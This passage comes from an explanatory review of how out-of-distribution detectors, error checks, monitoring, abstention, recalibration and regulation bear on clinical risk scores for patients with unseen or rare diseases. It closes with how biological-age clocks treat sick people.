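Other detectors don't use the risk model and instead learn what patients' data normally look like. One example is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's measurements into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the originals. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) used one that compressed 56 measurements from intensive care patients into 20 numbers. The unfamiliarity score is the reconstruction error, the total squared difference between the original and rebuilt values. Accurate rebuilding depends on some measurements being predictable from others, so a patient whose measurements don't follow the usual relationships should have a large error.

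Probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA) is a simpler, linear relative. It assumes that each patient's measurements are

*x* = *Wz* + μ + noise

where *z* is a short list of hidden numbers and *W* is a grid of weights that turns them into measurements. If *z* and the noise follow bell curves, the model gives every possible patient a probability density *p(x)*, and the unfamiliarity score is −log *p(x)*.

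A normalizing flow can represent more complicated data. It learns a reversible function *g* that turns the training patients into a simple bell-shaped cloud with density *N*. The density of the original data is then

log *p(x)* = log *N(g(x))* + log |det *J(x)*|

where *J(x)* contains the slopes of *g*. The last term corrects for how much *g* stretches or squeezes the space around the patient.

All of these models can miss a new disease. Ibrahim and colleagues note that an autoencoder's error may not rise if the autoencoder can still reconstruct the unfamiliar signal. If the training patients vary widely and patients with the new disease all have values near the average, a density model will rate the new patients as more typical than the training patients.

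### The 2023 benchmark

In 2023, Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared 24 detectors on 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. Seven detectors modelled the data directly. The other 17 used the output or internal values of a network trained to predict death in hospital. The researchers tried these 17 with a plain network, a ResNet (which adds shortcuts between layers) and a transformer.

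For the far-OOD test, they trained on one database and counted patients from the other as unfamiliar. For the near-OOD tests, they split a single database. In one, they trained on patients older than 70 and counted younger adults as unfamiliar. In another, they trained on patients first admitted to a heart and blood vessel unit and counted patients from other units as unfamiliar. The table gives detection AUCs for some of the methods.

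| Detector | eICU: other database | eICU: younger patients | MIMIC-IV: other database | MIMIC-IV: other care units | MIMIC-IV: younger patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.500 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.568 |
| PPCA | 0.967 | 0.513 | 0.998 | 0.751 | 0.568 |
| Flow | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.874 | 0.318 | 0.516 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet | 0.969 | 0.516 | 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.554 |
| Nearest neighbour, ResNet | 0.912 | 0.501 | 0.930 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
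| Softmax confidence, plain network | 0.512 | 0.463 | 0.134 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Softmax confidence, transformer | 0.743 | 0.481 | 0.661 | 0.776 | 0.534 |

The autoencoder separated the two databases almost perfectly, but it was close to chance at separating younger patients from older ones. To flag 95% of the younger patients, it would also have had to flag 94.3% of the older ones in eICU and 90.7% in MIMIC-IV.

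The separation of the databases may have little to do with the patients' health. The inputs included how many times staff recorded each measurement, which varies between hospitals. A detector that responds to this variation will flag a routine patient from a new hospital and may miss an unusual patient from the old one.

Softmax confidence did much worse than chance for the plain network trained on MIMIC-IV. Its AUC was 0.134, meaning that in about 87% of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar patient, the network was more confident about the unfamiliar one. The transformer reduced this false confidence, but in a small artificial example it still became more confident as inputs moved away from the data in some directions. A more accurate risk model does not guarantee better detection, since the transformer was the best of the three networks at predicting death, but the ResNet with Mahalanobis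 distance was better at separating the databases.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues defined the near-OOD groups by age, sex, ethnicity and type of care, not by disease. A hospital can find patients under 70 by checking their age, so it needs no detector for them. Many people of 65 and 75 have similar vital signs, so low AUCs are unsurprising and are weak evidence of how well a detector would recognise kidney failure. The care units are a closer substitute for disease because they treat different conditions. On those groups the autoencoder reached an AUC of 0.794, but the flow scored 0.318, which means it usually rated patients from other units as more typical than the heart patients it was trained on.

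Azizmalayeri and colleagues accept that overlap between the groups may explain some of the poor results, but point out that detectors also struggled when the difference was clear. When they multiplied one measurement by ten, the best AUC was 0.844 in eICU and 0.784 in MIMIC-IV. In the 2020 intensive care experiment, which did leave out whole diagnoses, no method detected them reliably either.

### What weak detection means on a ward

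Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a disease missing from the training data. If a detector flags 10% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950, it produces 5 true flags and about 48 false ones, and misses 45 patients with the disease.

If staff flagged 5% of patients at random, they would find two or three of the 50, so the detector finds only two or three more. The lack of a flag is hardly reassuring, because about 4.8% of unflagged patients have the unseen disease, compared with 5% of all patients.

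A detector with a higher AUC catches more unfamiliar patients, but fewer than one might expect from the AUC. The next table shows this for a false alarm rate of 5%, assuming that the unfamiliarity scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width.

| Detection AUC | Patients with the disease caught, out of 50 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2–3 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 10% |
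| 0.7 | 9 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 16 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 28 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 47–48 | 50% |

The rarer the disease, the larger the share of flags that are false. If only 5 patients in 1,000 had the disease, even the detector in the last row would produce about 50 false flags for every 5 true ones. Staff who learn that most flags are false may start to ignore them.

### Choosing patients for a test

Developers therefore need to know how a detector performs on the patients their own score is likely to meet. Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend testing it on three kinds of group:

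- patients outside fixed entry rules, such as an age limit
- patients outside rules that depend on their current state, such as those on a ventilator
- patients with a new disease or one that is rare in the training data

Developers can test a detector on patients they already excluded from the training data. If there are too few of these patients, developers can withhold one group at a time from the training data and train a new detector each time.

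Zadorozhny and colleagues tested detectors of unfamiliar patients at an Amsterdam intensive care unit, for a score that predicts whether patients will die or return within a week of discharge. In one test, patients further from being well enough to leave should look less like patients on their last day, so a good detector's AUC should rise with the number of days left. It did for every detector but one. The flow detected patients four or five days from discharge almost perfectly.

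They also tested the detectors on 130 patients with COVID-19. The autoencoder and PPCA had AUCs above 0.70, and the flow's was above 0.90. This is the most encouraging result for an unseen disease in intensive care records, but the virus may not fully explain it. The flow's AUC was also above 0.90 for 140 patients with suspected COVID-19, some of whom presumably did not have it. The public version of the hospital's ordinary records covers 2003 to 2016, so changes in treatment or record-keeping could have made the pandemic patients look unfamiliar. A fairer comparison would use patients without COVID-19 from the same months.

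The guidelines also warn about rare outcomes. Only 4.9% of the Amsterdam patients died or returned to intensive care. A detector might flag such patients as unfamiliar because the training data contain few of them, even though the risk score is meant to find them. Developers should therefore check unfamiliarity scores separately for patients with and without the outcome.

Another recommendation is to calculate which measurements contributed most to a flag and ask doctors whether those measurements make sense as reasons for it. A flag caused by dangerous blood acidity is useful, but one caused by an unusual number of temperature readings may not be.

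Zadorozhny and colleagues advise against detectors based on the risk model's confidence and prefer models of the data. The 2023 benchmark supports the advice against confidence-based detectors, but distance-based detectors could compete with models of the data in its tests. Local testing matters because the flow did consistently well in the Amsterdam data, but in the Boston data it did worse than chance at recognising patients from other care units.

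No set of tests can cover every disease. Developers have to guess in advance which patients will be unfamiliar, and the guidelines leave open how to choose between detectors that do well on different groups of patients.

### Catching extreme activations

A later remedy deals with the false certainty that makes confidence-based detectors fail. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, proved that if a network's certainty approaches 100% as a measurement grows without limit, at least one value in its last hidden layer must also grow without limit. They therefore add a penalty for unusually large values:

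new score = old score + λ‖max(*k(x)* − τ, 0)‖

Here *k(x)* lists the values in the last hidden layer, and τ is a threshold that familiar patients rarely exceed. The formula subtracts τ from each value, replaces negative results with zero and measures the overall size of the result. The weight λ keeps the two parts of the score on a similar scale. For hospital records, the researchers set τ at 1.1 times the 99.9th percentile among familiar patients, so they needed no examples of unfamiliar ones.

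In network A, the hidden unit ReLU(*x* − 1.0), where *x* is creatinine, never exceeds 0.2 during training, so its ceiling is set at about 0.22. For a patient with a creatinine of 6, the unit outputs 5.0. This exceeds the ceiling by 4.78, so the detector raises an alarm even though the network gives its prediction a probability close to 1. If creatinine is missing and the software inserts 0.9, the unit outputs zero and the penalty is zero.

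In one test on eICU patients, the researchers multiplied a single measurement by 1,000. The remedy raised the AUC of softmax confidence with a ResNet from 0.132 to 0.936. When they multiplied the measurement by only 10, the AUC rose from 0.479 to 0.695. The remedy made almost no difference to Mahalanobis distance, which already had an AUC of 0.936 when the measurement was multiplied by 1,000, and it added little for the transformer.

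The penalty also helped several detectors tell the two hospital databases apart. But it is designed for patients whose data produce extreme values inside the network, and a disease that causes an unusual mix of moderate values may not produce those extremes. Azizmalayeri, whose July 2026 thesis includes this method, still concludes that detectors find obvious cases but have difficulty with subtle ones.

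### Unseen diseases in scans and skin images

Images contain far more detail than a table of vital signs, so a disease may be easier to detect in them. But in an early study, *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020), Cao, Huang and colleagues tested detectors on chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and tissue slides, and found that they failed to flag unfamiliar images that were close to the training data (near-OOD images).

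More recent figures look much better. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on several kinds of medical image. In one experiment, a network had learned to distinguish the brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. The unfamiliar images were scans showing stroke damage or brain tumours, and CT scans, which use X-rays instead of magnetic fields. The best four detectors, all based at least partly on the network's internal values, had average AUCs of 0.96 to 0.99, compared with only 0.535 for softmax confidence.

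But the stroke and tumour scans came from other collections, so they may have differed from the original scans in more than the disease. The same four detectors also scored 0.96 to 1.00 when the unfamiliar scans came from people in the original study and differed only in the scanner or type of MRI image. A detector that responded only to the equipment could therefore have flagged the stroke scans without detecting any stroke damage.

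The tissue slides allowed a better test. The top detector on these slides combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, including early layers that respond to simple features such as edges and colours. It was almost perfect when the cell type, species, scanner and laboratory all changed, but its performance fell sharply when only the cell type changed. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that much of its success came from differences in how the images were made. The researchers had also tuned it on examples of unfamiliar images, which a hospital facing a new disease would not have.

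A network trained to identify instruments in surgical images barely responded to light smoke in the background, because the smoke did not affect its task. The same network averaged 79% confidence when it labelled a familiar image as a grasper, a common surgical tool, whether or not the label was right. It averaged 94% when it gave that label to images from robotic surgery, which it had not been trained on.

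Detection of unseen skin diseases falls between these extremes. The method in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.86 on two collections of skin images, and 0.91 on images of bowel tissue. Its accuracy on familiar images rose in the same order, from 73% to 88% to 98%. Unfamiliar diseases may be easier to notice when the familiar ones are easy to tell apart, although three datasets are too few to establish this.

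### Unseen diseases in electrocardiograms

ECGs provide a cleaner test because researchers can withhold one disease while keeping the rest of the data collection the same. Ibrahim and colleagues used 21,799 ten-second recordings from 18,869 patients. They removed every recording with a given type of heart disease from the training data, then tested whether detectors could distinguish those recordings from others in the same collection.

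One of their detectors, Deep SVDD, trains a network to place familiar recordings close to a fixed central point and uses the squared distance from that point as the unfamiliarity score. They also ran one network repeatedly, with random units switched off each time, and measured how much its predictions disagreed. The table gives the AUCs for four of their methods and includes a separate test on unusable, noisy recordings for comparison.

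| Left out of training | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD | Flow | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickened heart muscle | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Faults in electrical conduction | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Changes in the ST segment and T wave | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Heart attack | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| None (noisy recordings) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |

The best AUC for each disease was between 0.71 and 0.81. These results are well above the age results in the 2023 benchmark but close to the autoencoder's 0.79 for patients from other care units. If the scores followed the bell curves assumed in the ward example, these detectors would flag between a fifth and a third of patients with the unseen disease at a 5% false alarm rate. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test recordings to choose the best version of each detector.

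ECGs worked better than vital signs, probably because heart disease can directly change the shape of the electrical signal, whereas many different conditions can affect heart rate or temperature. But the intensive care and ECG studies also tested different patient groups, so the type of data may not explain the whole difference.

No method was best for every disease. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that heart attacks and changes in the ST segment and T wave are hard to detect as unfamiliar because their ECG patterns overlap with those of other diseases. For example, thickened heart muscle can also alter the ST segment and T wave, so removing one diagnosis from the training data may not remove its pattern. Disagreement may work better in these cases because it responds to features that matter for diagnosis, while an autoencoder can rebuild the unfamiliar signal too well to flag it.

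*Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters* (Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, tested a diffusion model, which adds noise to a recording and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction should leave out signs of an unfamiliar disease and so differ greatly from the original. For heart attacks, the model's AUC was 0.518, barely better than guessing.

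In the 2026 study, the researchers also used Deep SVDD to filter recordings before a network diagnosed the familiar diseases. They added realistic noise to about 16.5% of the recordings and counted a decision as correct if the system rejected an unsuitable recording or made all the right diagnoses for a suitable one. The filter raised the share of correct decisions by 15.0 to 19.4 percentage points, depending on the disease left out.

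Part of that gain may come from rejecting noisy recordings, which the detectors recognised much more easily. The researchers also chose the rejection threshold after seeing the results, and the system had to reject between 22% and 35% of all recordings to perform best. When heart attacks were the unseen disease, only 63% of decisions were correct, even with 35% of recordings rejected. A correct rejection counted as much as a correct diagnosis, although the rejected patient still needs a diagnosis.

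## Which unfamiliar patients get wrong scores, and what can be done?

An OOD detector measures how unusual a patient's data are, but a hospital needs to know whether the patient's risk score is wrong. A score is wrong if it is far from *q(y|x)*, the true risk for people with measurements *x* in the place where doctors use the score. Detectors use only *x*, so they cannot measure this error directly.

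### Unusual but right, ordinary but wrong

A patient whose liver, kidneys and circulation are all failing may have blood results more extreme than any in the training data, so a good detector would flag the results as unfamiliar. But the patient is obviously in danger, and a score that has learned to link low blood pressure and acidic blood to higher risk will correctly predict a high risk of death.

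Tocilizumab, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, blocks a signal that makes the liver produce C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. If a woman taking it develops a serious infection, the marker can stay normal and she may have little fever. Her measurements resemble those of thousands of healthy people, so a detector that receives only those measurements is unlikely to flag her as unfamiliar. A score trained on people who don't take the drug would probably underestimate her risk.

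Error is also harder to observe than unfamiliarity. If a patient with a predicted risk of 10% dies, the prediction may still have been correct, because one in ten such patients is expected to die. Researchers can therefore measure error only across groups of patients, and the results depend on how they choose the groups.

### Disagreement with a second model

Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, grouped patients by comparing a risk score with a second model built from the same data. They tested the method on GRACE, an established score that is not a neural network. GRACE estimates the risk of dying within six months of an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, such as a heart attack. Their data covered 43,063 patients, of whom 7.15% died. GRACE's developers had used 13,777 of these patients, which left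 29,286 for testing.

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the development patients into those who died and those who survived, and calculate the averages and covariance matrix of each group.
2. Use these figures to generate at least a million artificial patients of each kind, assuming that their measurements follow bell curves.
3. Run the artificial patients through GRACE. For each predicted risk *r*, calculate β, which is how common that prediction is among artificial deaths divided by how common it is among artificial survivors.
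4. Combine β with π, the overall share of patients who die, to get a second estimate of the risk: *P* = βπ / (βπ + 1 − π).

The unreliability score is the gap between the two estimates, *U* = |*P* − *r*|. Suppose GRACE estimates a patient's risk at 30%, and this prediction is twice as common among artificial deaths as among artificial survivors. If 7% of patients die overall, the second estimate is 13% and *U* is 0.17. That would put the patient among the 1% with the least reliable predictions, whose *U* was above 0.11.

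Myers and colleagues measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival). They divided it by the Brier score of a model that gives everyone the group's average risk. Among the least reliable 1% of patients, GRACE underestimated the risk of death, and its error was significantly higher and its AUC significantly lower than for other patients. *Toward Clinically Useful AI*, a short summary of the study, describes GRACE's performance in this group as "close to random guessing". The difference in error was modest when the researchers compared the less reliable half of patients with the more reliable half.

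They also tested a model that predicts strokes in hospital, using 16,618 patients, only 85 of whom had a stroke. The AUC was again lower among the least reliable 1%, but the difference in error was not statistically significant.

The trust score, an existing method, did worse at finding GRACE's errors. It compares a patient's distance from training patients who had the predicted outcome with the distance from those who had the other outcome. GRACE performed about as well on the 1% of patients with the lowest trust scores as on everyone else, and the stroke model was better at ranking the least trusted patients by risk than at ranking the rest. Distance from the training patients was a poor guide to where these two models failed.

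But *U* is seriously limited as a way to find unfamiliar patients because it depends only on the predicted risk. Two patients with a GRACE risk of 30% always have the same *U*, even if one resembles thousands of training patients and the other has a disease missing from the data. The flagged patients may therefore have similar predicted risks, which could explain part of the low AUC. The underestimated risk is better evidence of a fault than the low AUC, although the least reliable 1% of each test sample included only about 59 patients.

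Myers and colleagues first defined the gap using a second estimate based on all the patient's measurements, which could separate those two patients. They replaced it with *U* because *U* is easier to calculate. They warn that a low *U* does not show that a prediction is accurate, since both models may lack the information needed to predict a patient's outcome.

### Deaths after heart-valve implantation

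A more direct approach is to measure error separately in familiar and unfamiliar patients. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, did this with data from the Netherlands Heart Registration on people who received a new aortic valve through a catheter. They used the five largest hospitals, with 10,693 patients, 3.3% of whom died within 30 days. They took each hospital in turn as the new site and used data from the other four to fit a logistic regression that predicted death. Logistic regression is not a deep network, but the same test would work for one.

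The researchers trained an autoencoder on records from the other four hospitals and used its reconstruction error as the unfamiliarity score. They counted a patient at the new hospital as unfamiliar if the error was above the 90th percentile for the original patients. About a tenth of the original patients would therefore have counted as unfamiliar too.

They chose the Brier score as their main measure because the overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for the two groups:

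overall error = (share familiar × error in familiar) + (share unfamiliar × error in unfamiliar)

An invented example shows how this average can hide a failure. If 90% of patients are familiar, with a Brier score of 0.027, and the other 10% have a Brier score of 0.080, the overall score is 0.032. The error in the unfamiliar group is three times as high, but it raises the overall score by only 0.005.

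In all five hospitals, the model's error was markedly higher for unfamiliar patients. Hospital 2 shows most clearly how a good overall result can hide poor performance in one group. It was the only hospital where the model's overall performance matched its performance on held-out patients from the original hospitals, yet the error for its unfamiliar patients was still much higher.

The opposite happened at Hospital 4. The overall result suggested that the model transferred poorly, but when Azizmalayeri and colleagues gave more weight to patients who resembled the original ones, the gap shrank or disappeared, as it also did at Hospitals 1 and 3. At Hospital 4, error rose gradually with unfamiliarity, then jumped in the most unfamiliar tenth of patients. The researchers conclude that the original hospitals could still use the model if a detector withheld predictions for very unfamiliar patients.

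The Brier score may exaggerate the difference between the groups, because it rises with the death rate even when predictions are as good as possible. If 3% of a group die and every patient is correctly given a 3% risk, the Brier score is 0.029. If both figures are 10%, it is 0.090. Azizmalayeri and colleagues did not correct for this, as Myers and colleagues did, so some of the extra error could come from a higher death rate among unfamiliar patients. The AUCs also differed between the groups, which suggests that the death rate does not explain the whole difference. The study does not report calibration for each group, so it does not show whether the model overestimated or underestimated the risk of unfamiliar patients.

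The groups were also small. If a tenth of Hospital 2's 2,203 patients were unfamiliar, and those patients died at the hospital's average rate, only about seven of them would have died.

Patients at Hospital 5 may look familiar but get wrong scores. The gap there remained more pronounced after reweighting. The death rate was 2.8% among the reweighted patients, compared with 3.4% at the other hospitals, so similar patients may have had a lower risk at Hospital 5. That would be a concept shift, which no detector based on patients' measurements can find. But the difference is about ten deaths among 1,672 patients, which could be due to chance.

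### An alarm that does not need outcomes

Both studies used records of which patients died. A hospital that has just started using a score doesn't have that information yet, and for a ten-year risk it would have to wait a decade. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method that checks for signs of failure using only the patients' measurements and the model's predictions.

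D3M looks for the kind of disagreement that networks A and B show about kidney failure. If two models give a patient opposite answers, at least one is wrong. The method works in three stages:

1. **Training.** The network's last layer learns a bell curve for each output instead of a single value. Drawing from these curves gives many alternative sets of predictions.
2. **Calibration.** The software takes a batch of familiar patients and calculates how often each alternative set disagrees with the main prediction. It records the highest disagreement rate, then repeats the process with many other batches.
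3. **Use.** The software calculates the same figure for a batch of new patients. It raises an alarm if the figure is higher than in, for example, 90% of the familiar batches.

With that setting, about one batch in ten would cause a false alarm if nothing had changed. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm in three tests where the model's performance was known to have deteriorated.

| Change in the data | Batches of 10 | Batches of 20 | Batches of 50 |
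|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Lymph node slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Everyday photographs from a newer collection | 40% | 45% | 74% |

The heart disease results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50. A competing method detected 98% of those batches. D3M's main practical advantage is that it doesn't need the original training records once the hospital starts using the model, which avoids some privacy problems.

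Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days among general medical inpatients. When they trained the model on records from before 2018 and applied it to later ones, its performance hardly fell and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added increasing numbers of older patients to the test data, its performance dropped and D3M detected the change. A useful monitor has to detect harmful changes in a hospital's patients without raising alarms over the many harmless ones.

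An alarm applies to a whole batch and does not show which patients caused it. In a batch of 50, one patient with an unseen disease can raise the disagreement rate by at most 2 percentage points, which normal variation could easily hide. A hospital could instead form batches from patients who share a rare diagnosis, but finding even ten such patients might take years.

The theory behind D3M also assumes no concept shift. A drug that hides signs of infection breaks this assumption, so the alternative models could all give the same wrong answer.

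### Withholding the score

If a detector flags a patient, the simplest response is to withhold the score and leave the decision to a doctor. Researchers call this abstention or selective prediction. They have often assumed that doctors who receive no prediction will decide just as they would have without the software.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They handled three cases without AI and then six with AI predictions. For about half of the clinicians, the software withheld wrong predictions and displayed a message saying that it deferred to them. The table covers only decisions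 for which the AI prediction was wrong, except for a small share for which the researchers deliberately withheld a correct prediction.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians missed needed treatments about as often as when they saw wrong advice. Some may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had to confirm that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software and by 2 points among those who had, although Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare these groups.

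This was an online survey about common conditions, so the effect could be larger or smaller on a ward or for a rare disease. The software also chose which predictions to withhold by checking them against the true diagnoses. A real detector couldn't do this, so it would show some wrong predictions and withhold many more correct ones.

Patients with rare diseases would lose their scores most often. In the earlier ward example, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 would flag patients with the unseen disease about 11 times as often as other patients. Some of the withheld scores would have been correct, like the one for the patient with several failing organs. If a hospital also uses the score to decide who gets a bed or a scan first, a patient without a score could wait longer.

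Referring the patient to a specialist is safer than leaving the score blank, because someone then has a duty to assess the risk. But referral causes delay, and few doctors may have experience of the disease. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which concerns language models used in medicine, distinguishes referral from having the software request more information about the patient. That information would help if a missing creatinine result had hidden kidney failure, but not if the model had never learned what a high creatinine implies.

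### Recalibrating and retraining

A hospital can instead try to correct the score. Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its predicted risks to match the outcomes that doctors have observed. A common method fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to recent patients:

logit(new risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(old risk)

Recalibration takes little computation and needs far fewer patients than retraining. But most of a hospital's data comes from patients with common diseases, so a correction fitted to all patients may not improve the scores of those with a rare disease. Recalibration also keeps the scores in the same order if *b* is positive. Network B in the creatinine example gives people with kidney failure a lower risk than healthy people, and recalibrating it for the whole hospital would leave them in that order.

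Fitting a separate correction for the rare disease would solve part of this problem, but it requires enough patients with known outcomes. Suppose the score gives 40 patients with the disease an average risk of 5%, and 8 of them die. The observed death rate of 20% strongly suggests that the score is too low, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 36%.

Retraining can change how the model uses each measurement, so it could correct an error that recalibration can't, but it needs the most data. If 20 of 100,000 training patients have a disease, they contribute 0.02% of the terms in the average loss, so getting their scores wrong barely raises it. Giving them more weight could make the network fit the peculiarities of those 20 people. Retraining can also change the scores of patients with common diseases, as the experiments with different random seeds showed, so the hospital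 would have to test the new model on everyone again.

Retraining can make a model worse if doctors have acted on its earlier predictions. Vaid and colleagues (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2023) found that when doctors' use of a model helped at-risk patients avoid bad outcomes, later models trained on those patients' records performed worse. Suppose a score correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of death, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves that risk. The records will show 20 deaths, and a model retrained on them could learn that such patients have a 20% risk. If doctors then treated similar patients less intensively, more of them would die.

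### What standards and device rules ask for

Reporting standards can at least show doctors which patients were missing from the training data. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) contains a 27-item checklist for studies of prediction models that use regression or machine learning. Its glossary describes training data as "ideally representative" of the people the model is meant for, and sets a firmer standard for test data, which should be representative. It defines fairness as not discriminating by attributes such as age, ethnicity, sex or socioeconomic status, but does not list rare disease as an example. The checklist governs only reporting, so a study could follow it fully and still describe a model that fails for patients with rare diseases.

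PROBAST+AI, a related tool, helps reviewers judge whether a study's methods are sound. It has 34 questions about quality and bias and six items on whether the study applies to the reviewer's own question, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* explains that the first part covers where the data came from and how representative they are. A reviewer could therefore mark down a score tested only on healthy volunteers if its developers intended it for hospital patients.

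In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. It recommends what manufacturers should include in an application and how they should develop and maintain the device, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The guidance also covers data management and reducing bias, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026). It was still a draft in May 2026. In October the FDA named AI among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

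The FDA has already finalised its guidance on planned updates, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer can describe future changes in its original application and then make them without applying again (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). This could make it easier to retrain a score as records of a rare disease accumulate, but it does not require anyone to collect those records. Testing before approval also remains uneven. The think tank Paragon Health Institute noted in a May 2026 paper that many approved devices lack robust clinical evaluations, and cited a 2025 study in which AI devices without validation were more likely to be recalled.

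The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is more explicit about data. It classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device. Developers of high-risk AI must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and must look for gaps in the data. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

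The Act requires data to be representative for a score's intended purpose, so a developer could comply by stating that the score is not meant for people with a particular disease. That would warn doctors who read the instructions but leave those patients without a score. It would also do little for patients whose disease is still undiagnosed.

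## Can people with disease be included when their correct score is unknown?

Nobody knows a sick person's correct biological age, so developers who add patients to an aging clock's training data have no label (correct answer) for them. Ecker, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Imaging-derived biological age across multiple organs links to mortality* by training clocks for seven organs on healthy people only, whose actual age is the nearest substitute for that label.

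### Giving everyone their actual age

The simplest way to include sick people is to label them with their actual age too. *Construction and validation of a DNN-based biological age and its influencing factors* (Huang, Da and colleagues, 2025) did this with 18,261 adults from a large Chinese cohort, about 30% of whom had a diagnosed disease. The network's average error was 3.66 years, but it predicted death hardly better than actual age did, with an AUC of 0.694 compared with 0.690. More than 5,600 participants died, so a shortage of deaths does not explain the result.

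Among people of the same age and similar habits, each extra year of age gap was still associated with a 2.9% higher death rate. But smokers looked no older than people who had never smoked, and obese people looked about eight months younger than people of normal weight. A network that had learned to discount signs of illness could produce results like these, as proponents of training only on healthy people would expect. Huang and colleagues did not train a healthy-only version for comparison, so the cause remains uncertain.

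### Forgiving errors of less than five years

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepQA*, let sick people's actual ages guide the network only loosely. Their clock estimates age from gene expression, a measure of how active each of more than 14,000 genes is in a tissue sample. For a healthy person of age *a*, the loss is the size of the error, |*ŷ* − *a*|, where *ŷ* is the estimate. For a person with a disease, they use a "hinge" loss with a margin Δ:

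loss = |*ŷ* − *a*| if |*ŷ* − *a*| ≥ Δ, and 0 otherwise

They set Δ to five years, so estimates of 56 and 64 for a 60-year-old patient both give zero loss. An estimate of 67 gives a loss of 7, the same as for a healthy person, and training pushes it back towards 60 until it is within the five-year margin.

The margin builds in an assumption that disease shifts biological age by less than five years. If a patient's body resembled that of a 75-year-old, training would treat the right answer as an error of 15 years. Inside the margin, the loss does not favour older estimates over younger ones, so the network cannot learn from it that disease makes people older. With a margin of zero, the method is the same as labelling everyone with their actual age. With a very wide margin, the patients' ages have no influence, and the result should be close to training on healthy people only.

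Qi and colleagues used 3,060 samples from 31 datasets, 1,355 from healthy people and 1,705 from people with a disease. They measured each clock's error on healthy people, then checked whether it showed significantly accelerated aging in five diseases. The table compares DeepQA with some of the other models they tested.

| Model | Training samples | Average error in healthy people | Diseases judged correctly |
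|---|---|---|---|
| DeepQA | Healthy and sick | 4.82 years | 5 of 5 |
| DeepQA | Healthy | 5.30 years | 2 of 5 |
| Random forest, most variable genes | Healthy, all datasets together | 6.82 years | 1 of 5 |
| Random forest, most variable genes | Healthy, one model per cohort | 7.97 years | 4 of 5 |
| Random forest, genes that differ with age | Healthy, one model per cohort | 8.31 years | 4 of 5 |
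| Convolutional network | Healthy | 8.78 years | 4 of 5 |

The lower error may simply reflect having more than twice as many training samples. The main comparison doesn't include a version of DeepQA trained on everyone with the ordinary loss, which would show whether the margin made any difference. A more accurate clock also isn't necessarily better at detecting disease, as the brain clocks showed and *Extracting biological age from biomedical data via deep learning* reports.

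Three models trained only on healthy people classified four diseases correctly, despite much larger errors. The random forests suggest one reason other healthy-only models did badly. They gave four correct answers when each cohort had its own model, but the version using the most variable genes gave only one when it was trained on all the cohorts together. All its training samples were healthy in both cases, so the drop came from mixing tissues and laboratories rather than from the absence of sick people.

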